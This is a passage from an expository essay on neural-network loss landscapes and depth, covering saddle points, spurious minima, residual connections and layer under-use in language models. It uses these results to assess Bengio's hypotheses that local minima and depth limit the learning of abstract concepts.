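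In an influential 2014 paper, *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre, Bengio and colleagues argued that the main obstacle in large networks is saddle points with a high loss, not local minima. A critical point, where the gradient is zero, is a minimum only if no direction leads down. Suppose that every direction curved up or down with equal probability, independently of the others. With ten parameters, one critical point in 1,024 would curve upwards in all directions, and with a thousand parameters practically none would. Real curvatures are not independent, but physicists had already obtained a similar and more precise result for random functions of many variables. In such functions, a large share of the directions lead down at a critical point with a high loss. That share shrinks as the loss gets lower, so nearly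 all local minima have a loss close to the lowest one.

Dauphin and colleagues tested whether networks behave like random functions by training a small network with one hidden layer on reduced versions of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The critical points they found had more downward directions when the loss was higher, as expected from the theory. Many curvatures were also close to zero, which suggested that plateaus surround the critical points and can look like minima.

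Dauphin and colleagues also explained why ordinary methods do badly near saddle points. Suppose a learner is 0.001 away from a saddle point along a direction with curvature −2. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 moves it further away, as it should, but only by 0.0002. Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature, which gives a larger step of 0.001, but the negative curvature reverses the step's direction and the learner lands on the saddle point. They proposed dividing by the absolute value of the curvature instead, which moves the learner 0.001 in the right direction and doubles its distance from the saddle point. Their method reached lower losses than the usual ones on several deep and recurrent networks. If changing the optimiser in this way ends a stall, the learner was not at a true minimum.

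In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2014), Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues derived a similar result for ReLU networks by relating them to a spin glass, a model of disordered magnets. In the model, the lowest critical points lie in a narrow band just above the global minimum (the lowest loss of all), and the number of local minima outside the band shrinks exponentially as the network grows. Consistent with this, small networks in their experiments sometimes ended at poor minima and large ones hardly ever did.

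The derivation makes the strong assumptions that every path through the network receives its own independent random input and that whether a path is active does not depend on the data. Kawaguchi (2016) points out in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* that Choromanska and colleagues' simplified loss does not depend on the target or the non-linear function. This matters for Bengio's argument because a model in which every target has the same loss cannot show whether abstract targets have worse minima than simple ones.

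The experimental evidence that saddle points are common in large networks is also weaker than it seemed. Dauphin and colleagues found their critical points with Newton's method, which can fail when many curvatures are close to zero, as they are in neural networks. Frye and colleagues tested a Newton-type method on a network without non-linear functions, whose critical points are known exactly, and it found them. When they added a smooth non-linear function to the same network, the method usually stopped where the gradient was many orders of magnitude larger. Yet these points showed the same relation between loss and downward curvature that the earlier studies had reported. Those studies may therefore have measured places where the slope had stopped changing without reaching zero. Saddle points may still be common in large networks.

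### Theorems for and against poor minima

Exact results are possible for linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies and adds. Kawaguchi proved that for such a network with squared error, whatever its depth and layer widths, every local minimum is a global minimum and every other critical point is a saddle point. The proof assumes only mild conditions, namely that the network has at least as many inputs as outputs and that the data are not degenerate in certain ways. *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (2017) gives a simpler proof by showing that every local minimum of a deep linear network corresponds to a local minimum of a shallow linear model. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends the result to any convex loss without corners, provided the hidden layers are not too narrow, and shows that the result can fail when the loss has corners.

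Kawaguchi found that every saddle point has a direction of negative curvature when a network has one hidden layer, but that some have none when it has two or more. For instance, the loss (uvw − 1)² has zero curvature in every direction at the origin, although it falls when all three weights grow together. If each weight starts at 0.001, gradient descent needs about 5,000 steps to bring them all to 0.1, compared with 26 for the two-weight loss (uv − 1)².

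These theorems are only about network depth. A deep linear network can compute only linear functions, so its possible targets don't differ in target depth. Kawaguchi extended the result to ReLU networks by assuming that whether a path is active does not depend on the input or the weights. But in a real ReLU network it depends on both, and that dependence makes the network non-linear.

Once non-linear functions are present, poor minima do exist. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied a target that is about as simple as a non-linear one can be, the sum

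ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + … + ReLU(xₖ)

with inputs drawn from a normal distribution. The learner also adds up k ReLU units, each with adjustable weights on all the inputs, so it can match the target perfectly. They proved that for every k from 6 to 20 the loss has local minima that are not global. The result also holds with more inputs, and, if there are enough of them, for nearly all targets of this kind with randomly chosen weights. Their loss is the expected error over the whole distribution of inputs. That is the quantity Bengio's argument concerns, and most other theorems in this field deal with training error instead.

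The proof is a rigorous version of the gradient and curvature tests. A computer ran gradient descent until the gradient was almost exactly zero. At that point, for a move of length t in any direction, the change in the loss is at least

−gt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6

where g is the size of the remaining gradient, λ is the smallest curvature, and B limits how fast the curvature can change. If g is tiny and λ clearly positive, this expression is above zero at some small distance in every direction. The loss on a small sphere around the point is then higher than at its centre, so there must be a minimum inside. With six units the sphere had a radius of about one ten-millionth. Safran and Shamir verified the numbers with exact arithmetic to exclude rounding errors.

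At the minimum for six units, five of the learner's units are nearly correct. Each has a weight of 0.99 on one input, but also a weight of 0.31 on x₁, which should have its own unit. The sixth unit has a weight of −0.60 on x₁, which is the wrong sign. To reach the perfect solution, this weight would have to change sign while the other units' weights on x₁ went to zero, and every small step in that direction raises the loss.

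Gradient descent reached such minima more often as the problem grew. Safran and Shamir ran it from 1,000 random starts for each size, and it ended at a poor minimum in 0.3% of runs with 6 units, 34.6% with 10, and 94% with 20. It failed less often when the learner had more units than the target. With a 10-unit target, an 11-unit learner failed in only 0.1% of runs. One extra unit helped less for larger targets (49.1% of runs still failed with a 19-unit target), but no run failed with two or more extra units, for learners of up to 20 units.

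The minima were also rather good. With six units the loss was about 0.025, compared with about 1.02 for a network that always gave the average answer, so the stuck learner had removed more than 97% of the error. With 20 units it had removed about 99%. These are true local minima, but they don't seem like the failure to form a concept that Bengio had in mind.

Researchers believed for years that a network with one hidden layer has no poor local minima if it has at least as many hidden units as training examples. Sun and colleagues explain that the old proof was mistaken, because it showed only that a tiny push from any point leads to a path along which the loss steadily falls to a global minimum. A poor local minimum can also have this property if it is flat. They give the loss (1 − vφ(w))² with φ(w) = −(w − 1)²/8. At v = w = 1 the loss is 1, and no small change lowers it, because vφ(w) cannot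 rise above zero while v is positive. But the loss stays at 1 along the line w = 1, and once v is negative, changing w lowers the loss, which reaches zero at v = −8 and w = 2. Gradient descent that starts close to (1, 1) will still settle nearby, because the gradient there moves v towards zero only very slowly.

*Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (2019) disproved the old claim by showing that, however wide the network, some training sets produce poor local minima. These training sets have specially chosen target outputs, and the theorem doesn't establish how often such minima occur with natural data. But Sun and colleagues describe proofs that wide networks with increasing non-linear activation functions have no "spurious valleys", or regions from which every route to a global minimum goes uphill at some point. Other proofs show that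 gradient descent reaches a global minimum in extremely wide networks.

All of these wide-network results concern training error. A network with as many units as examples can bring that error to zero by memorising the examples, without learning the concept behind them.

### Splitting a neuron

Widening a network also changes the minima it already had. Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari showed how in 2000, by duplicating a hidden unit (in this context usually called a neuron). Suppose a small network contains a neuron whose contribution to the output is aσ(wx), where w is its input weight, a its output weight and σ a smooth non-linear function. Suppose also that the network is at a critical point. The construction has four steps:

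1. Add a second neuron with the same input weight w.
2. Divide the old output weight between the two neurons, so that one has γa and the other (1 − γ)a. If a = 2 and γ = 0.3, the output weights are 0.6 and 1.4.
3. The two contributions add up to aσ(wx) for any γ, so the wider network computes the same function and has the same loss.
4. The gradient is still zero. For each output weight it equals the gradient for a in the small network, and for the two input weights it equals γ and 1 − γ times the gradient for w. All the original gradients were zero.

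Since γ can be any number, one critical point becomes a line of them. The neighbourhood of a critical point can also be very flat, so a learner that comes near such a line may slow down as if it had reached a minimum.

Whether the line traps a learner depends on what happens when the two neurons move apart. Shift the first input weight by (1 − γ)δ and the second by −γδ, where δ is small. The first-order effects cancel, and the loss changes by about

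½ H γ(1 − γ) δ²

For the original neuron, H is a times the sum, over the training examples, of the network's error multiplied by σ″(wx)x², where σ″ is the second derivative of σ. The product γ(1 − γ) is positive for γ between 0 and 1 and negative outside that range. So if the small network was at a local minimum and H is positive, the points on the line with γ between 0 and 1 are local minima and the rest are saddle points. If H is negative, the points between 0 and 1 are saddle points and the rest are local minima.

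With several inputs, H becomes a matrix. If it is positive in some directions and negative in others, the whole line consists of saddle points. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2026) proves these rules for any number of copies of a neuron, assuming one hidden layer, a smooth non-linear function and squared training error. It also proves that a saddle point of the small network always turns into a set of only saddle points. A local minimum with a loss above zero turns into a set that contains some saddle points, except in a few degenerate cases. For example, if small changes in a neuron's input weights do not change its output at all, every point in the set is still a minimum.

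The extra neurons give the learner ways to reduce the loss that the small network lacked. This may partly explain why one or two extra units made such a difference in Safran and Shamir's experiments, although those used ReLU units, which the theorem does not cover. But Ding and colleagues classify only the points that come from the smaller network. A wider network can also have poor minima of its own, and parts of a mixed line are still minima.

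Learners do sometimes end up on these stretches. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) trained networks with one to five hidden neurons on a target with two inputs, using 100 to 1,600 random starts for each size. When the neurons had no biases (a bias is an adjustable constant that a neuron adds to its weighted inputs), 10% to 30% of the runs settled on a stable stretch. In these cases, networks of different sizes had exactly the same loss, because some of the neurons in the larger ones were duplicates. Such cases nearly vanished when the neurons had biases. This may be because a bias adds a row and a column to H, and so another direction in which its sign can differ. Practical networks usually have biases, and networks with several layers or outputs must meet a further condition before a stretch is stable, so the original lines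 seem to be a minor obstacle in practice.

### Channels that look like minima

Martinelli and colleagues found a more common kind of stall near these lines. In what they call a channel to infinity, the input weights of two neurons approach each other while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions. Take two neurons with input weights w + ε and w − ε and output weights 1/(2ε) and −1/(2ε). Their combined output is

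[σ((w + ε)x) − σ((w − ε)x)] / (2ε)

which approaches xσ′(wx) as ε shrinks, where σ′ is the slope of σ. At ε = 0.1 the output weights are 5 and −5, and at ε = 0.01 they are 50 and −50, yet the function hardly changes. The pair has become a new kind of unit that multiplies its input by an adjustable gate.

The loss keeps falling along the channel, but ever more slowly. Martinelli and colleagues calculated that its slope shrinks in proportion to ε³, so a tenfold increase in the output weights makes the slope a thousand times smaller. The walls of the channel also get steeper, with the largest curvature growing in proportion to 1/ε². Gradient descent cannot go beyond the point where this curvature equals 2 divided by the learning rate, so a learning rate 100 times smaller would take it only about ten times further along.

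A channel combines a plateau with an ill-conditioned valley, and gradient and curvature tests can mistakenly classify it as a flat minimum. It can be recognized by a pair of neurons whose input weights are nearly identical and whose output weights keep growing. Martinelli and colleagues used criteria like these to examine 4,420 networks with up to three hidden layers, trained from ordinary random starts. They found a substantial share of the networks in channels for every type of target, and a larger share when the target was rougher. They expect channels in large modern networks too, but had not yet measured how often they occur.

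Ending up in a channel is not necessarily bad, since networks in channels had about the same range of losses as those at ordinary minima. In one small example, the best possible solution lay at the end of one of two channels. Stochastic gradient descent got stuck near the entrance, but the loss was already low because the pair of neurons approximates the gated unit even there. By the definition above, a learner in a channel is at an effective local minimum only if a clearly better solution exists somewhere else.

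### Consequences for the Local Minima Hypothesis

If the hypothesis meant true local minima, these results would count against it. Safran and Shamir proved that expected error can have poor local minima when the learner has almost no spare units, but the loss there was still low. The poor minima in very wide networks depend on specially chosen targets. We can't be sure that people have enough spare units to avoid poor minima, since one brain must store a great many concepts in the same synapses, but the number of synapses does not suggest a shortage.

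Bengio's wording is broad enough to still apply despite this. It includes learners that cannot improve in most directions but could still escape, which is close to how he and his co-authors described saddle points two years later. For a brain with a limited lifetime, a long plateau would also have much the same effect as a permanent trap.

But this makes the hypothesis a claim about how long learning takes. A learner whose training stalls for a day may still reach the concept. For plateaus to set a limit, they would have to last for years in a human brain, and none of these studies offers a way to estimate that. This also somewhat weakens the hypothesis as an argument for culture. Small steps alone cannot escape a true local minimum, so outside help is an obvious remedy. But spare neurons or a better learning rule may be enough to get past a saddle point or a valley, and evolution could have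 supplied either.

None of this work varies target depth. Safran and Shamir's target needs only one level of non-linear computation, and their learners still got stuck in 94% of runs at the largest size. Failures increased with the number of units that had to learn separate roles. Their result supports the claim that learning by small steps can stall, but gives no reason to expect it to stall more often on concepts that take many levels to compute.

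## Deeper networks: why they once trained badly and what changed

When Bengio proposed the Deeper Harder Hypothesis, adding a third or fourth hidden layer to a network often made results worse. Engineers now train networks with hundreds of layers, and the changes that made this possible help explain why deeper networks used to train badly.

### The experiments behind the premise

Before 2006, researchers usually started a network from small random weights and trained all its layers together. That year Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues introduced unsupervised pre-training, which prepares the layers one at a time and needs no labelled examples. One version, the stacked denoising autoencoder, has four steps for a network that classifies images:

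1. Set a random selection of each image's pixels to zero, and train a single layer to reconstruct the original image.
2. Keep that layer fixed, and train a second layer in the same way on the first layer's outputs.
3. Continue until the network has the desired depth.
4. Add an output layer, and train all the layers together on labelled images by gradient descent.

The last step is ordinary training, so pre-training changes only where that training starts. In an early study of the method, *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues concluded that pre-training mostly helps optimisation, by putting the weights near a good local minimum.

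Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010), in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, ran the larger experiments that Bengio relied on two years later. They trained networks with one to five hidden layers on MNIST's handwritten digits. For each depth, they first searched for the best layer width, learning rate and other settings, then repeated the training from up to 400 random starts. Without pre-training, the error on new digits rose after the second hidden layer, the number of very bad runs grew sharply, and networks with five hidden layers did not train at all. With pre-training, the error fell steadily from one layer to four and rose only at five. At two layers, the average error was 1.77% without pre-training and 1.37% with it.

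Erhan and colleagues also tested whether different runs found the same solution. They compared the networks' outputs, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function. At each stage of training, they joined a network's outputs on all the test images into one long list of numbers, then plotted the lists in two dimensions so that similar ones lay close together. The plot contained 50 networks with pre-training and 50 without, all with two hidden layers. Runs of the same type moved together for about seven passes through the data, then separated and stayed apart. The pre-trained networks remained in a small region, far from all the networks without pre-training.

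Bengio took this to mean that the loss has a huge number of local minima and that random starts practically never reach the better ones. The plot can't show that the runs ended at minima, since runs that ended on separate plateaus would look the same. Erhan and colleagues checked the loss around some end points on a simpler task with triangles and squares. It rose in all seven directions they tried, but a network has many thousands of directions, and they thought calculating the full curvature would take too much computation.

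### Better optimisation or less overfitting

If randomly initialized networks get stuck at a high loss and pre-training avoids this, pre-trained networks should reach a lower training loss. Erhan and colleagues found this with one hidden layer, but not necessarily with more. At the same training loss, the pre-trained networks did better on new digits.

They also repeated an experiment by Bengio and colleagues, who had limited the top layer to 20 units so that it could not memorise the training set and hide the failings of the lower layers. Bengio and colleagues had found a lower training error with pre-training, but they had stopped training early. When Erhan and colleagues trained for longer, the pre-trained networks ended with a higher training error and a lower error on new digits. On this evidence pre-training worked mainly as regularisation, meaning anything that steers a learner away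 from solutions that fit only the training examples. The suspicion that ordinary overfitting explained some of the harm from depth was therefore justified, at least for MNIST.

One experiment supports Bengio more directly. Erhan and colleagues randomly distorted the MNIST digits to produce ten million different training examples, so the networks kept seeing new examples and had little opportunity to overfit. Without pre-training, a network with three hidden layers still did worse than a network with one, and the advantage of pre-training did not fade as the number of examples grew. The pre-trained three-layer networks did well, which shows that good weights existed and that the networks without pre-training had stalled at an effective local minimum. Each network had only one random start, but the gap persisted over millions of examples.

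### How a long chain weakens the gradient

Extending the two-weight network of the previous section to a chain of L weights shows how depth alone can slow training down. The correct output is still the same as the input. If all the weights have the value w, the loss for an input of 1 is

½ (wᴸ − 1)²

The gradient for any one weight is the error, wᴸ − 1, multiplied by all the other weights. With five weights of 0.1, the product of the other four is 0.0001, so each weight barely moves. In general, each weight grows at the rate wᴸ⁻¹(1 − wᴸ). Integrating the reciprocal of this rate from w = 0.1 to w = 0.5 gives the time needed for that growth, measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

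| Number of weights L | Size of the gradient at w = 0.1 | Time from w = 0.1 to w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.099 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 331 |
| 10 | 0.000000001 | 12.5 million |

At a learning rate of 0.1, the five-weight chain takes about 3,300 steps to train, and half of those steps are spent raising w from 0.1 to 0.126. The delay comes from a plateau that gets longer with every added weight, not from a local minimum. Large starting weights make the gradients too large instead. With 20 weights of 1.5, the gradient for each is about 7.4 million, so a step of any normal size would move the weights far past the solution.

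Researchers call these problems vanishing and exploding gradients. Bengio and two co-authors had analysed them in 1994 for recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly. In a network with non-linear units, each layer multiplies the backward signal by its weights and by the slope of the unit's function. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, was then a common choice, and its slope is never more than 1/4.

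We can estimate the effect for the networks that Erhan and colleagues trained, assuming that they all used sigmoid units. Each starting weight was a random number between −1/√k and 1/√k, where k is the number of inputs to the unit, so its variance was 1/(3k). If the layers are equally wide, each unit's backward signal is a sum over k weights, which makes its variance a third of the variance in the layer above. The sigmoid's slope reduces the variance by at least another factor of 16. Together, these effects shrink the variance at least 48-fold per layer and the typical size of the signal about sevenfold. The first hidden layer would therefore receive a signal about 330 times weaker than the last in a network with four hidden layers, and about 2,300 times weaker in one with five. This fits the depth at which their training broke down.

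Erhan and colleagues tested whether pre-training helped merely by giving the weights a better size. They recorded the distribution of each layer's weights after pre-training, then trained from new random weights drawn from it, which kept the sizes but removed the learned pattern. With two hidden layers, this lowered the error only from 1.77% to 1.69%, compared with 1.37% for real pre-training. But they reported the test only for one and two hidden layers, where the signal passes through few layers, so it can't rule out that poorly scaled weights caused the trouble at four and five.

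### Initialisation, rectified units and normalisation

Xavier Glorot and Bengio proposed one remedy in 2010, choosing the starting weights so that signals keep their size from one layer to the next. In the calculation above, this means that the number of connections k, the variance of the weights and the average squared slope must multiply to 1.

Rectified units (ReLUs) make this easier. Their slope is 1 when they are active and 0 otherwise, so a signal passes through an active unit at full strength. A sigmoid unit's slope falls towards zero when its input is large in either direction. About half of the ReLUs are inactive for a given input at the start of training, so the average squared slope is 1/2, and the weights should have a variance of 2/k. Kaiming He and his colleagues at Microsoft Research published this rule in 2015.

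Good initial weights don't guarantee that signals keep their size, because the weights change during training. Batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in the same year, addresses this by subtracting each unit's average over the current batch of examples and dividing by the standard deviation. The next layer then receives inputs of a similar size. Two adjustable numbers per unit let training set a different average and scale if that helps.

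With these three remedies, researchers could train networks of 20 or 30 layers directly, but adding more layers could increase the error. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain networks, in which each layer feeds only the next, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. A 56-layer network had a higher error than a 20-layer one on both the training images and new ones. With 110 layers, the error exceeded 60%. On ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, a 34-layer network had a higher training error than an 18-layer one throughout training.

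These comparisons are better evidence for the Deeper Harder Hypothesis than anything Bengio had in 2012. Overfitting can't explain the deeper networks' higher training error. Kaiming He and colleagues also showed that a better solution must exist, because the 56-layer network could copy the 20 layers of the smaller network and let the other 36 pass their input on unchanged, which would give it the same error. Gradient descent did not find this solution or any other as good. Training the ImageNet networks for three times as many steps did not close the gap, so the deeper one was at an effective local minimum in the sense defined earlier.

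Vanishing gradients are an unlikely cause here. Kaiming He and colleagues used good starting weights and batch normalisation, and checked that gradients had a healthy size in all layers. They suspected that deep plain networks converge exponentially slowly but did not establish why.

### Residual connections

He and colleagues solved the problem by changing what each group of layers has to learn. In a residual network, a block of two or three layers computes a function F(x) of its input x, and a direct connection adds the input back:

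y = x + F(x)

If a residual block works best by passing its input on unchanged, the weights in F only have to shrink to zero, whereas a plain block would have to reproduce its input exactly using non-linear units.

In the chain of weights, the corresponding change is to write each factor as 1 + u instead of w. We also need a new target, because a chain with u = 0 already returns its input. If the output should be twice the input, the loss is

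½ ((1 + u)ᴸ − 2)²

At u = 0 the gradient for each factor is 1ᴸ⁻¹ × (1 − 2) = −1 for any chain length. The output takes about 0.74 units of time to rise from 1 to 1.9 with two factors and 0.23 with five, so the longer chain is now faster.

In this example, the benefit of writing 1 + u comes entirely from the starting point. Gradient descent follows the same path in a plain chain started from w = 1, because the parameters differ only by a constant. Residual connections do more in a real network, where the input also bypasses the non-linear functions and so reaches later layers undistorted. However, they do not prevent signals from growing. If every u in a chain of 50 factors is 0.1, the output is 117 times the input. Very deep residual networks still need normalisation or some other control on the size of each block's contribution.

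With residual connections, He and colleagues reduced the error of the 34-layer ImageNet network from 28.5% to 25.0%, below the 27.9% of the 18-layer network. On CIFAR-10, the error on new images fell from 8.75% with 20 layers to 6.43% with 110. A 1,202-layer network reached a training error under 0.1%, but its error on new images was 7.93%. The team attributed this to overfitting, since the network had 19.4 million parameters and only 50,000 training images. Individual layers also changed the signal less in deeper networks.

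Residual connections may not remove the effect of depth completely. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) compared simplified plain and residual networks, averaging over ten runs. Going from 32 to 44 layers multiplied the training loss by about 3.5 in the plain networks and by 1.5 in the residual ones. The plain 44-layer network needed a learning rate ten times smaller than the others to train at all, so part of the increase in its loss may be due to slower progress over a fixed number of passes through the data.

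### A thousand layers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting and observing the results. Networks in this field typically still had two to five layers long after image recognition had moved to hundreds, because extra layers improved performance little or made it worse. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues trained networks with up to 1,024 layers to steer simulated robots to a goal in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025). They used residual connections, layer normalisation (which rescales a layer's outputs separately for each example) and a smooth relative of ReLU.

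Wang and colleagues used contrastive reinforcement learning, which uses no demonstrations. Its critic learns to judge whether an action and a later state belong to the same stretch of the agent's experience, and its actor learns to choose actions that the critic associates with the goal. They scored each agent by how many of 1,000 time steps it spent near its goal. Going from 4 layers to as many as 64 multiplied the score by 2 to 5 on robot-arm tasks and by more than 50 on some simulated humanoid tasks. Eight layers of 256 units also did better than four layers of 2,048 units on all three tasks where they compared the two, although the wider network had far more parameters.

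The improvements often came in jumps at particular depths. With 4 layers the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked there. In a maze where a wall blocked the way, the 64-layer agent collapsed, while a 256-layer agent learned to vault over the wall. These jumps could mean that some behaviours need a minimum depth, but Wang and colleagues did not measure how many steps each behaviour takes to compute.

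A deeper agent might do better because it explores more and so collects better data. To separate this effect from any advantage in learning, Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same experience, which a third network gathered. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the third network was deep, but both did badly when the third network was shallow. The benefit of depth therefore depended on having data that covered the task.

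The benefit of depth also depended on the learning method. Several established methods that estimate future reward step by step gained nothing from more than four layers, and some got worse. Contrastive learning also benefited little when it trained only on a fixed set of recorded data. At 1,024 layers the actor's loss exploded early in training, so the team limited the actor to 512 layers and used 1,024 only for the critic. Residual connections and normalisation were evidently not enough by themselves to make depth useful.

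### How language models use their layers

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have residual connections throughout. For each token, the network keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to those numbers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

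Where a transformer normalises its signals affects which layers learn well. The original design normalises the stream after each layer's output is added to it. *Mix-LN* (2024) showed that the gradients in early layers of this design vanish at the start of training. Most current models use Pre-LN, which normalises only the copy of the stream that enters each layer. This gives early layers healthy gradients, but the gradients shrink towards the later layers. In a Pre-LN model with 130 million parameters, removing most layers after the first made almost no difference to performance.

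Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* that nearly half of the layers in popular models such as Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen contribute less than expected. They attribute this to Pre-LN, and a rough calculation shows how it could have this effect. If every layer added an independent contribution of size 1, the stream would have a size of about 4 after 16 layers and 8 after 64. Normalisation divides by that size, so a given change in the stream would alter the input of layer 65 only half as much as the input of layer 17. Later layers would respond less to earlier ones, and their own contributions would be a smaller share of the total. According to Sun and colleagues, the variance of the stream grows exponentially with depth, faster than in this calculation, and the deepest layers pass the stream on almost unchanged.

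Their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, divides the normalised input of layer number l by √l. It gave better results than earlier schemes in models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters, but it is less clear that the method works by making later layers more useful. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) applied three measures of how much a model uses its later layers and found no visible benefit from LayerNorm Scaling. In most of the tests, models that started with fewer layers and gained more during training did use their later layers more. Layer-wise pre-training also built networks up gradually, though without labels and one layer at a time.

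Two further studies varied depth. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) trained Pre-LN models with 12 to 32 layers and kept all other settings the same. Layers in the deeper models were less effective and more redundant, although gradients need not become unstable as depth grows. *LayerRoPE* (2026) tested models with up to 512 layers and tuned the learning rate separately for each method and depth. Models that normalise after each addition failed to train at 192 layers or more, and LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96. Pre-LN improved up to 256 layers but had a higher loss at 512. DeepNet, an older method designed for very deep transformers, improved at every depth, and the paper's new method, also called LayerRoPE, had the lowest loss throughout. The Deeper Harder Hypothesis still held for some standard designs in 2026, but only at depths far beyond those of 2012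 networks, and other designs avoided the problem.

### Refinement instead of composition

A network can train well without using its layers to build concepts on top of one another. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for such composition in open models, mainly the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half had a large effect, but skipping one in the second half hardly affected the processing of later tokens, except for a few layers at the top. The second half still mattered for the token being predicted, and seemed mostly to adjust the probabilities of candidate tokens.

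Csordás and colleagues found that models did not use more of their depth on harder problems. They calculated a depth score, the average position of the layers weighted by their influence on later tokens. The score stayed about the same across difficulty levels of mathematics problems and across questions that require different numbers of steps, with 20 examples per level. They also trained linear maps to predict the activity inside a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from that of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative position matched best, as if the larger model spread the same computation over more layers.

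*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found similar under-use in Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to follow instructions or to reason at length. These are all open models from 2024 and 2025, so the strongest systems of late 2026 may behave differently.

A further study tried to work out how such models benefit from depth at all. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, reasoned that if layers build up levels of abstraction, easy tokens should need fewer layers and stop changing early. In a model with about 400 million parameters, 99.6% of tokens instead received small updates of similar size throughout the middle layers. Most of the exceptions were the first tokens of documents. They then fitted a formula to about 200 published data points from language models of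 different sizes:

L = a/mᵖ + b/ℓ^q + c/Dʳ + L₀

Here m is the width, ℓ the number of layers, D the amount of training data and L₀ the loss that no model can avoid. The fitted value of q was 1.2 ± 0.3, so the part of the loss that depends on depth is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. If this part is 0.10 with 32 layers, it would be about 0.05 with 64 and 0.025 with 128.

Liu and colleagues think that the middle layers act like similar estimators whose errors partly cancel when added together. This would explain the slow return, since averaging more estimates reduces their error only gradually. The exponential savings in the theorems on depth apply only to networks in which each layer builds on the results of the one before. The fit supports this explanation only partially, because other mechanisms can give a similar formula. Liu and colleagues therefore compared the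 models with small networks trained on known functions before settling on this explanation.

A network may under-use its depth because no clearly better solution exists, in which case it is not stuck in an effective local minimum. Predicting ordinary text, for example, may mostly reward small adjustments to the probabilities. Csordás and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems. These models used more layers for later steps of a calculation, and used still more of their depth for the answers when they did not also have to predict the largely unpredictable text of the questions. A transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly also used more of its depth. On one set of harder multiplication and division problems, its accuracy was 36% with question prediction and 63% without it, while the ordinary transformer's accuracy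 rose only from 41% to 48%. Both the prediction task and the way the network shares its weights therefore seem to affect whether training produces composition.

### What remains of the premise

The remedies for deep networks still trained them by small steps. They changed where training starts, how the network represents its functions and how large the signals are, and in most settings these changes made added layers help rather than hurt. The trouble Bengio observed was real, but it came mostly from choices that engineers could correct, so it gives little support to the idea that coordinating many levels is hard for any local learner.

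Bengio's argument about people is even weaker where it depends on network depth. He estimates that the visual cortex has 5 to 10 levels, and plain networks with 18 to 20 layers already trained well without residual connections once they had suitable starting weights and normalisation. A brain would need an equivalent of these to keep its learning signals at a useful size, but evolution has had a long time to produce one. Bengio also allows that the brain may pass signals through the same areas many times to compute an abstract concept. In that case the comparison is less favourable, because the brain would resemble the recurrent networks in which he first studied vanishing gradients.

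Bengio suspected that the training procedures of the time did not use the full capacity of deep networks and might therefore fail to learn very high-level abstractions. This suspicion has held up better than the paper's hypothesis. The studies of language models show similar under-use in networks that train without visible difficulty. Whether this is a failure depends on the task. Spreading the work over many similar layers does little harm if the task needs only a few levels of composition.

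## Functions whose gradient carries almost no signal

If the gradient is nearly the same whichever function a network should learn, the learner takes almost the same step whether or not that step leads towards the target. Suitable starting weights, normalisation and residual connections keep gradients at a useful size, but they don't solve this problem. Whether it occurs depends on the function, so it is worth checking whether the target's depth matters. Parity is the standard example, and we can calculate how little information about the target its gradient contains.

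### The gradient signal for parity

Suppose that each input has d bits, written as +1 or −1, and that a fair coin decides each bit. The target is the product of the bits in some subset S:

χ_S(x) = product of xᵢ over all i in S

The product of the bits in S is −1 if an odd number of them are −1, and +1 otherwise, so it is a parity. The learner does not know which of the d bits are in S, which leaves 2ᵈ candidates.

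Take half the average squared error as the loss, and write E for the average over all inputs. Let f be the network's output and g the rate at which that output changes with one particular parameter. The gradient for this parameter is

E[f g] − E[χ_S g]

The term E[f g] is the same for every target. The gradient signal is E[χ_S g], the only part that depends on S.

Any two different parities are uncorrelated. Their product is the parity of the bits that belong to only one of the two sets, which is +1 as often as −1. The parities therefore behave like perpendicular axes, and Parseval's identity, a version of Pythagoras's theorem for functions, gives

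sum over all S of E[χ_S g]² = E[g²]

For example, suppose there are two bits, and g is 4 when both are +1 and g is 0 for the other three inputs. The four parities are the constant 1, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂. The product of g and any one parity averages 1 over the four inputs, so the squares of these four averages add up to 4. The average of g² is 16/4, which is also 4.

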